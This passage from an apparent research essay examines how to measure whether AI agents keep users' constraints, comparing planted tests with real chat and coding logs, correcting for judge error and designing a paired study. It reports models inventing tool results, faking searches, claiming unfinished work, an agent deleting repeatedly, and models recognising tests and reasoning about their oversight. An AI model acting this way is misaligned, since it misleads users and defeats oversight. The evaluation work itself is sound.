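A synthetic question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas one real student just wrote "Timetable?". The last row covers only the 165 student questions that had a matching source, so the unanswerable ones didn't lower the score. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested sources would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, the same as the best search program.

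The synthetic questions also favoured a slower system. A hybrid search, which matches keywords as well as meaning, found the right source for 89.6% of them, compared with 84.9% for a search by meaning alone in the same database. On the students' questions, the hybrid scored 52.7% and the simpler search 54.5%. That difference is only three questions out of 165, so although Kucia and Gawlik describe it as a reversed ranking, it is safer to conclude that the hybrid's advantage disappeared. The hybrid still took 2.7 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for the simpler search.

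The survey may exaggerate the contrast, because people filling in a form probably write less than they would to a chatbot. The researchers also used the generator's default settings, and better instructions can produce more natural questions. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), a model was given human queries as examples and wrote search queries for scientific papers. Annotators compared 150 of these with other queries without knowing the source. They found the model's queries about as realistic as human ones, and preferred both kinds to queries that a model had written without human examples.

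However, those annotators saw the queries in pairs. Even if every question in a set is believable, the set can still cover the wrong topics in the wrong proportions, which was a large part of the problem in Warsaw. The same could happen with constraints if an evaluator checks that each one sounds natural but not how common it is.

Wording can also differ in ways that are hard to notice in a single example. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found spelling errors in about 16% of people's queries and 5% of those AI agents wrote when searching on their own. The agents weren't trying to imitate people, but an evaluator who has a model write constraints may also get text with fewer spelling errors than users' own.

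### Correcting for the wrong mix

If a planted test has the wrong proportions, an evaluator can sometimes correct the result afterwards. As with positions in a conversation, the overall loss rate is an average weighted by each category's share of users' constraints. In SWE-chat, Salle and colleagues counted 96 feature requirements among 269 constraints, or 35.7%. Summaries lost 6 of them (6.2%) and 45 of the other 173 (26.0%), so

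overall loss = 0.357 × 6.2% + 0.643 × 26.0% ≈ 19%

Now suppose that an evaluator plants every kind of constraint except feature requirements, and that the test measures each category's loss rate exactly. With the other categories in their real proportions, the test would forecast a loss of 26%. For every 1,000 constraints, it would predict 260 losses when users would see 190. Every rate in the test is right, and the error comes entirely from the missing category. (For someone who only wants to know about the other categories, 26% is the correct answer.)

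Reweighting repairs a test that has too few feature requirements, as long as it has some. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 planted constraints are feature requirements and 900 are not. At the rates above, summaries would lose about 6 of the first group and 234 of the second, for a raw loss rate of 24%. To match SWE-chat, each feature requirement should count 35.7/10 = 3.57 times and each of the others 64.3/90 = 0.714 times. The corrected rate is

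(3.57 × 6 + 0.714 × 234) / 1,000 ≈ 19%

If a test leaves out a category completely, there are no results to reweight. Even if the evaluator knows that feature requirements make up 35.7% of users' constraints, the loss rate for those requirements could be anything from zero to 100%. The overall loss rate could be anywhere from 0.643 × 26.0% = 16.7% to 16.7% + 35.7% = 52.4%. *SEQUOR* leaves out content constraints, so reweighting its 1,446 constraints can't show how often models lose a requirement to mention a puppy's black spots.

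The correction also requires the right share of constraints for each category, and those shares depend on who the users are. If feature requirements made up 60% of another group's constraints, the same category rates would give an overall loss of about 14%. Sorting constraints into categories is also uncertain. In Lior and colleagues' data, the classifying model put a request to keep a review "concise and academic" under length, although "academic" concerns style.

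Reweighting by category also requires that planted and natural constraints in the same category behave alike. Kucia and Gawlik's search questions from Warsaw did not meet this condition. Students' questions scored lower than synthetic questions on the same topic in six of the seven largest shared topics. Weighting the topics correctly would therefore have left much of the gap, because students also worded their questions differently. Similarly, if users phrase a scope limit more vaguely than an evaluator does, reweighting by category will not correct for that difference.

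Finally, users combine constraints. Requests in an earlier version of Lior and colleagues' dataset contained 3.25 constraints on average. In *SEQUOR*, accuracy with three constraints started lower than with one and fell further, though an answer counted as correct only if it satisfied all three. An evaluator who plants constraints one at a time can miss failures that occur only when several apply at once, even if the categories are weighted perfectly. To catch those failures, evaluators need to plant constraints in the combinations that users give.

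## How well can user logs serve as the yardstick?

The obvious way to check a planted test against real use is to compare it with logs of people's conversations with models. But logs also have errors, because the people in them are volunteers, users don't comment on many failures, and someone still has to decide which answers broke a constraint. If a log study overstates violations threefold, a planted test that agrees with it also overstates them threefold.

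### Three public logs

Lior and colleagues and *SEQUOR* both took their constraints from the million conversations published in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. Some groups of messages follow the same template, so scripts may have submitted them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions", in which users probe and compare models. A constraint in this log may therefore be a user's own test of the model, which is more like a planted constraint than something the user needed.

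For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they expect most users had some connection to IT. Links on Reddit probably brought in more people from certain forums. Nobody needed an account, which may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. Two automatic filters together flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic.

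SWE-chat, the source of Salle and colleagues' 269 constraints, is much newer. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered its sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each coding session alongside the code. The number of projects grew from 205 in April 2026 to 707 in September, but about 16% of the sessions still come from Entire's own project, and none come from private company code.

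| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 | January to September 2026 |
| Size | 1,000,000 conversations | 1,039,785 conversations | almost 18,000 sessions |
| People | 210,479 IP addresses | 204,736 IP addresses | 589 users |
| Models or agents | 25 models, mostly small and open | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | Claude Code (69%) and other coding agents |
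| User messages per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 | about 13 |

Average message lengths suggest that a typical WildChat conversation has roughly 1,900 tokens and a typical LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation fewer than 600. Very few in either log can approach the 100,000 tokens at which Wang and colleagues compacted their conversations. These two logs can show how models treat constraints in short chats, but only the third, SWE-chat, is much use for studying compaction.

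### Failures and pushback in SWE-chat

Most SWE-chat sessions went reasonably well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 from a judge model. But only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved versions. In Claude Code sessions, users objected on about half of prompts, interrupting the agent on 4.5% and pushing back against its work on another 45.7%. Claude Code paused to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

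Baumann and colleagues count bug reports, rejected work and corrections as pushback, so that 50% is not the rate at which agents break users' constraints. Their examples of corrections include both "I said X not Y", which is a complaint about a broken instruction, and "actually, let's do X instead", which may only mean that the user has had a better idea. Users also rephrase requests without complaining, and it can be hard to tell from the log whether they are repeating an old requirement or adding a new one.

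User logs can miss violations that an agent would have committed if the user hadn't interrupted it. The call an agent makes when it has finished its plan and is about to start work accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users apparently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed anything. If the plan would have broken a constraint, the log contains no violation, though the agent might have gone ahead if nobody had been watching. Supervised sessions are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do unsupervised.

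### People and sessions missing from the logs

Volunteers don't use chatbots the way other people do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. During the study, simple look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of requests in Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. By the end, requests to generate text made up 55% of WildChat conversations and 12% of Copilot conversations. Some of this gap exists because Copilot was part of a search engine. But WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, who also wrote more complex messages. From September 2024, the WildChat data contain so many templated messages, apparently sent by programs, that Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis.

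Frequent users probably give more constraints and state them more clearly, so the violation rate measured in WildChat could be higher or lower than the rate for everyone else.

SWE-chat has a more worrying gap. If a developer gives up on an agent's work entirely, the session never reaches the dataset. The average success score is 73.2, but if a share a of all sessions ended this way and deserved a zero, the true average would be

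73.2 × (1 − a)

which is 58.6 if a is 20%. Nobody knows what a is. A developer who discovers that the agent has ignored an instruction has good reason to throw the work away, so violations are probably more common in the missing sessions than in the recorded ones.

### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a search for complaints alone would miss them. Many of these users left, while others accepted a confident wrong answer or a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

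The share of failures that drew no complaint, 79%, is high partly because the conversations are short. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the share was 50%.

The labels are also less certain than they seem. Opus based its final verdicts on lists of signs, such as a user expressing frustration, that three models had tagged beforehand. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of the basic verdicts when both used these lists, but on only 86% when both read the conversations instead. The higher agreement with shared lists doesn't show that the lists were right.

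Even when users complain, software often misses it. In *WildFeedback* (2024), an automatic labeller found only 48.4% of the signs of dissatisfaction that human annotators had marked. If half of the failures in longer conversations draw a complaint and software catches about half of those complaints, an automatic count would include only about a quarter of the failures.

The models in WildChat are also out of date. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Comparing a 2026 model's score on a planted test with the original WildChat answers would therefore mostly measure two years of progress. Potts and Sudhof say most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so no user could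 have complained about them.

### When the judge is wrong

Researchers can avoid relying on user complaints by having an LLM judge check every answer, but then the judge's mistakes affect the result. *SEQUOR* is one of the few sources that measure these mistakes for constraints. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and, for each pair, had two strong models write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. GPT-oss-120B, the chosen judge, caught 98.8% of the violations but also wrongly flagged 11.5% of the compliant answers.

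The false alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a log (5%) break a constraint. The judge catches 49 of them but also flags 109 of the 950 compliant answers. The reported violation rate is then about 16%, more than three times the true rate, and over two-thirds of the flagged answers are compliant.

In general, if v is the true violation rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches and f the share of compliant answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate p is

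p = s × v + f × (1 − v)

and solving for v gives the correction:

v = (p − f) / (s − f)

With this judge, v = (p − 0.115) / 0.873, which turns the reported 15.9% back into 5%.

The same judge distorts a planted test much less if the test produces many failures. A true failure rate of 50% in the test would come out as 55%, while a true rate of 5% in a log would come out as 16%. Comparing the uncorrected figures would therefore make the two rates look closer than they are. Differences between models shrink too. If models A and B break constraints in the log at rates of 5% and 10%, their measured rates would be 16% and 20%, so B would look only about 1.3 times as bad as A instead of twice as bad. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models.

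The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f, the judge's false-alarm rate. The formula assumes 11.5%. If the rate in the log were actually 8%, the formula would turn a true violation rate of 5% into 1.2%, and if it were 15%, into 8.8%. One reason to expect a different rate in the log is that the validation used single exchanges, while a judge reading a log has to work out which earlier constraints still apply. The 11.5% may also be too high, because the researchers checked only some of the supposedly compliant answers by hand. A few may have broken their constraint and been flagged correctly.

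SWE-chat's pushback rate is less sensitive to such errors because it is close to 50%. The model that labelled pushback was right about whether a prompt contained any on 79 of 100 test prompts. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, the true rate behind the reported 45.7% would be

(0.457 − 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.21) ≈ 43%

No such correction is available for the constraints that summaries lost. Salle and colleagues' figure rose from 19% to 24.5% with a second judge, which was stricter in 22 of the 30 disagreements. The rate of agreement between two judges doesn't reveal s or f, so finding out which figure is closer to the truth would require labeling a sample of these constraints by hand and estimating s and f for each judge.

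### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried another way of using logs, which replaces the old model's reply with one from a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether this could forecast how often the new model would misbehave. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. Grader models then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing search results. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

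The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The researchers filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team saw the outcomes until the next day. The team later found mistakes in two of the comparison figures, and correcting them made the new method look less good.

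The researchers measured error as the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so a forecast of half or double the actual rate has an error of 2. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the error was generally no more than 2 to 5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Actual | Replay forecast | Forecast from stress test | Previous model's rate |
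|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The assumption in the last column, that nothing would change, did surprisingly well. Replay beat it in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. Replay helped more clearly where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 categories. For a rough idea of how often a new model will fail, the previous model's record may work just as well as replay.

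### The comparison with a stress test

The stress test in the table is the part of the study closest to the question of planted constraints. It uses real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21% of the relevant stress prompts, compared with 0.063% of its replies in real use, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so dividing all stress-test scores by the same number would not give the real rates.

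Williams and colleagues therefore worked out a separate conversion for each category, using the three earlier models. If x is the failure rate in the stress test and q the rate in real use, they fitted

log q = α × log x + β

and applied the result to GPT-5.4. For harassment and violence, the converted figures came closer to the actual rates than replay did. A test full of hard cases can thus forecast how often something happens, provided that past records of real use are available to calibrate it. The conversion failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 passed every stress prompt in that category, so the forecast fell to 0.7, about a sixteenth of the actual rate. The same could happen with a planted test once a new model stops failing it.

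Replay was more accurate than the converted stress test in 6 of 9 categories. Chance would produce an average advantage that large about 5% of the time, but the figure was 13% with the original forecasts from before the release. Replay had a clearer lead in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right for 12 and the stress test for 7.

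### Sources of error in the replay

The worst forecast was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why such errors occurred, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from technical differences between the replay and the product. These differences were the main cause of the largest errors and mattered more than changes in what users wrote between releases. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

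In a typical category, the real rate also varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, a planted test could appear to match or miss the real rate depending on which weeks a researcher took from the log.

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because it relies on OpenAI's private data, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An old public log is therefore still somewhat useful for current models if researchers replay the conversations instead of relying on the old answers.

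### Whether models recognise a test

Claude 3 Opus once remarked that someone might have inserted a sentence about pizza toppings to test it. Williams and colleagues measured how common such suspicions are by running GPT-5.2 on real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, including hand-written safety tests and standard coding and mathematics tests. The table omits the replayed conversations, whose rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on every measure.

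| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests) |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted, and a model that does suspect one may still behave as usual. But a second set of monitors judged that these suspicions influenced the model's decisions more often in safety tests than in replayed conversations.

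None of these tests planted a constraint in a long text, so the figures don't show how often models recognise that kind of test. A chat made of 128 strangers' conversations seems easy to recognise as artificial. Recognition could also bias the result in either direction. A model that recognises a test might follow an instruction more carefully than it would for a user, or it might treat an odd instruction as a trick and ignore it.

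### What the replay study says about constraints

The study measures misbehaviour in general, and none of its 20 categories is specifically for breaking a user's instruction. The closest are claiming to have finished a task without doing so and asking for needless confirmation. Because the replayed conversations contain the constraints users gave, in their own words, the results make it plausible that replay could forecast how often a new model breaks such constraints, but they don't show that it would.

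Judge error would be a bigger problem for constraints than for self-harm. The graders flagged only 3.7 replies in 100,000 for self-harm, so they can't have raised many false alarms in that category. If constraint violations were that rare, a judge that wrongly flags 11.5% of compliant answers would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. It would also make forecasts look better than they are, because the same judge labels both the forecast and the outcome. If replay predicted a violation rate of 3% and the true rate was 5%, the judge's false alarms would raise those figures to 14% and 16%, making the forecast seem nearly right.

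Replay also covers only a single reply, whereas Yue's agent kept deleting over many steps. In an agent session each step depends on what the tools return, and letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues worked on this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model simulated the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked that access. Replaying agent sessions therefore looks feasible, at least where a full copy of the files exists. The researchers used the method to forecast other kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.5, but they didn't count how often it broke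 the employees' instructions.

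## What comparison would decide the matter

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They tested planted and natural constraints with the same six compaction methods, but the two sets differed in type and came from different kinds of session. A study that could settle the question would vary only where the constraint came from.

### The paired design

The study would go as follows.

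1. Collect real sessions long enough for compaction and list the constraints in them. Salle and colleagues used a workable definition: the user stated the constraint explicitly, later behaviour could break it, and the user hadn't withdrawn it.
2. Pair each session with another real session that has no constraint of the same type. The two should use the same agent and be similar in task, length, number of user messages and number of other constraints.
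3. Plant a constraint of that type at the same position in the second session. The easiest way to match the wording is to borrow it, so "don't touch the login code" might become "don't touch the payment code".
4. Compact both sessions with the same models, summary prompt and length limit.
5. Have one judge label both groups without knowing which is which, and check a sample from each by hand to correct for judge error.
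6. Let the agent continue from each summary and record whether it breaks the constraint.

The researchers should then compare failure rates, model rankings and the effects of changes to the prompt separately, because planted constraints could match natural ones on one measure but not another. To compare effects, they could add "this is important" to half of the constraints in each group and check whether the phrase helps equally in both groups.

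### The missing constraint-free history

Ideally, a session with a constraint would be compared with the same session as it would have gone without the constraint. Deleting the constraint from the log doesn't produce that session. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to touch the login code. The agent may repeat the rule in its plan, avoid editing the login files and report at the end that it left them alone. All of this stays in the log after the user's sentence is deleted, so a summary could still include the rule. Deleting the agent's remarks as well wouldn't be enough, because without the rule the agent might have written different code.

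This matters more for compliance than for retention, because a judge can check whether a summary states a constraint without knowing what the session would have looked like otherwise. This is also why Wang and colleagues couldn't calculate effective retention for SWE-Natural.

There are three remedies, each with its own assumption.

| Remedy | What the researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
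| Regenerate the session | Run it again from the start without the constraint | Simulated users and tools behave like the real ones |
| Match it | Use another real session in which the user gave no such constraint | The sessions don't differ in any other way that affects the result |
| Plant before generation | Add the constraint before the agent starts work | The task and any scripted messages resemble real use |

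Regeneration needs someone to play the user, because the original messages may not make sense once the agent does something different. Language models are not yet very good at playing users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Some of the pushback in SWE-chat repeats an earlier instruction, and a simulated user who rarely objects would remove those repetitions.

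The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. An error of that size could hide or create a 10-point difference between planted and natural constraints. Researchers can estimate the error by also regenerating each session with its constraint kept and comparing it with the original log. Williams and colleagues used the same kind of check when they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4.

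Matching avoids simulation but compares different users. Someone who tells an agent to leave the login code alone may have fragile code, or may have seen the agent break it before. Matching on length and task doesn't remove these differences. The planted constraint also still goes into a finished log, so the agent can't respond to it.

Planting the constraint before generation gives the agent that chance. The inbox experiment and the ProgramBench rules both worked this way, but neither included ordinary user replies. Researchers could instead recruit people, as Zhou and colleagues did, and give a randomly chosen half of them a constraint to pass on to the agent. The other half would be a true constraint-free group. However, a person paid to play the owner of an inbox loses nothing when the agent deletes an email, so they may supervise the agent less closely than a real owner would.

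The remedies work best in combination. Researchers could plant each constraint twice, once in the finished log of the matched session and once before an agent starts the same task with the same files. Comparing the two would show how much the agent's own restatements help. Researchers could also rerun the sessions with natural constraints from the start, using the same simulated user, so that simulation errors affect both groups, though the errors would cancel out only if they were equally large in each.

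### How many sessions the study needs

Salle and colleagues' 269 constraints came from 44 sessions. If the constraints were independent, the standard error of their 19% loss rate would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 269) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

But constraints from one session share a summary, so a poor summary can lose several at once. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction, called the design effect:

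D = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Here n is the number of constraints per session and ICC is the intracluster correlation. The ICC is 0 if constraints from the same session are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a summary always keeps or loses all of a session's constraints together. With 6.1 constraints per session and an ICC of 0.2, D is about 2.02, so the 269 constraints provide only as much information as 133 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of D, which raises it to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for the loss rate widens from about 14–24% to about 12–26%.

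The true intraclass correlation (ICC) for lost constraints is unknown. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs in practice between 0 and 0.20. The ICC could easily be higher for constraints that depend on a single summary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

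For two groups with loss rates P₁ and P₂, Rutterford and colleagues' formula for the number of constraints in each group is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)² × D

The constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If summaries lose 19% of natural constraints and 29% of planted ones, each group needs about 571 constraints, or 94 sessions. The table shows the number of sessions per group for other cases, again with 6.1 constraints per session.

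| Planted loss rate, if the natural rate is 19% | ICC 0 | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 173 | 350 | 615 |
| 29% | 47 | 94 | 165 |
| 34% | 22 | 44 | 77 |

With an ICC of 0.2, a comparison of two groups of 44 sessions could reliably detect only a difference of 15 points or more. Fifteen points is about the whole gap between Wang and colleagues' planted constraints in research runs and natural ones in coding runs.

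Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average cluster size, n, gives too small a sample when cluster sizes vary. The standard fix is to replace n with n(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the number of constraints per session divided by the mean. If v is 1, the required sample rises from 94 sessions to 150.

Good matching reduces the number of pairs needed. If the loss rates of paired sessions have a correlation of r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce 94 pairs to 66. Summarising each session several times also helps, up to a point. In Miller's example with test questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, which corresponds here to the choice of sessions.

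Testing process instructions like Yue's would need a much larger study, because the 44 sessions contained only 39 of them. Detecting a rise in their loss rate from 36% to 46% would take about 376 instructions in each group, and so more than 420 sessions, even if the instructions were all independent.

Comparing effects also takes more sessions than comparing rates. If half of each group gets the added phrase, detecting a 10-point difference between its effects on planted and natural constraints takes about four times as many sessions as detecting a 10-point difference in rates. For wording, researchers can avoid running most of these sessions by summarising the same log with and without the phrase. They can't do the same for position by moving a natural constraint within the log, because the later turns already respond to it.

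Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the rates match, since the study may have been too small to detect one. The researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and conclude that the rates match only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. With 94 sessions per group, an ICC of 0.2 and true loss rates of 19% in both, they would reach that conclusion about 84% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines margins fixed in advance with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here would be to compare two random halves of the natural sessions. If repeated splits produced a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, the error bars would be too narrow.

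### Comparing rankings one pair at a time

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a good method for comparing rankings. It tests four systems that find debris on roads, using 76 real drone images and 200 synthetic ones. An image model made the synthetic images by adding debris to real drone footage, which is much like planting a constraint in a real session. The table shows the F1 scores.

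| System | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

Every system scored lower on the synthetic images, but the order stayed the same. To find out how much of that order was reliable, Zhi and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew a new set of images at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores, using the same draw for all four systems. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences between two systems gave an interval for that pair. They did this separately for the real and synthetic images and sorted the pairs into three groups:

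- preserved, if both intervals exclude zero and favour the same system
- reversed, if both exclude zero but favour different systems
- unresolved, if either interval includes zero

The order was preserved in three of the six pairs of models, reversed in none and unresolved in three. The preserved pairs were Gemini against each of the others. The two rankings were identical, but reporting only that would have hidden the lack of good evidence about the order of the other three models.

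Their second test compared four other detectors on 1,610 real and 446 synthetic images. Faster R-CNN fell from first place to last, which changed the order of three of the six pairs. But Zhi and colleagues didn't run the bootstrap on this test, and the detectors' scores on the real images ranged only from 18.3 to 20.5 out of 100, so some of the changes may be noise. The synthetic images also showed different kinds of scenes, including fires and illegal fishing, while the real ones came from a general drone benchmark. The scenes could therefore have changed the order, rather than the use of synthetic images. A study of constraints would have the same problem if it planted them in chats and took natural ones from coding sessions.

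To apply the method to constraints, researchers should draw whole sessions, with all their constraints, and keep matched sessions together. Drawing single constraints would ignore the clustering and make the intervals too narrow. Six summarisers would give 15 pairs, enough for some to look different by chance. Zhi and colleagues didn't adjust for this, but software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct the results across all pairs, including any a researcher might leave out of the report.

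### Which results would support each view

If agents broke natural constraints more often than planted ones, by more than the chosen margin, that would support the view that planted tests make models look better than they are. If shared words and reminders explain the gap, it should shrink when evaluators remove those aids from the planted test.

More failures on planted constraints than on real ones would support the view that the tests make models look worse. If the gap disappeared when researchers planted the constraint before the agent started, the problem would be inserting constraints into finished logs, and evaluators could fix it without giving up planted tests. If the gap remained, how well the constraint fits the task would be a more likely cause.

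The argument for planting constraints is that it can show what causes violations. That argument could hold even if failure rates differed between planted and natural constraints, but it requires changes to have similar effects on both. For example, if restoring a lost constraint halved violations of planted constraints, it should come close to halving violations of natural ones. If a fix clearly helped with planted constraints but not with natural ones, that would be strong evidence against using planted tests to choose fixes. Using the tests to choose models as well would require most pairs of models to keep the same order on natural constraints, and none to reverse. Using them to forecast how often models fail would require the difference in failure rates to stay within the margin.

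Planted tests could also overstate how often summaries lose users' constraints and understate how often agents break them. Summaries might lose planted constraints more often than natural ones because no agent had repeated them, while agents might break natural constraints more often because users word them vaguely.
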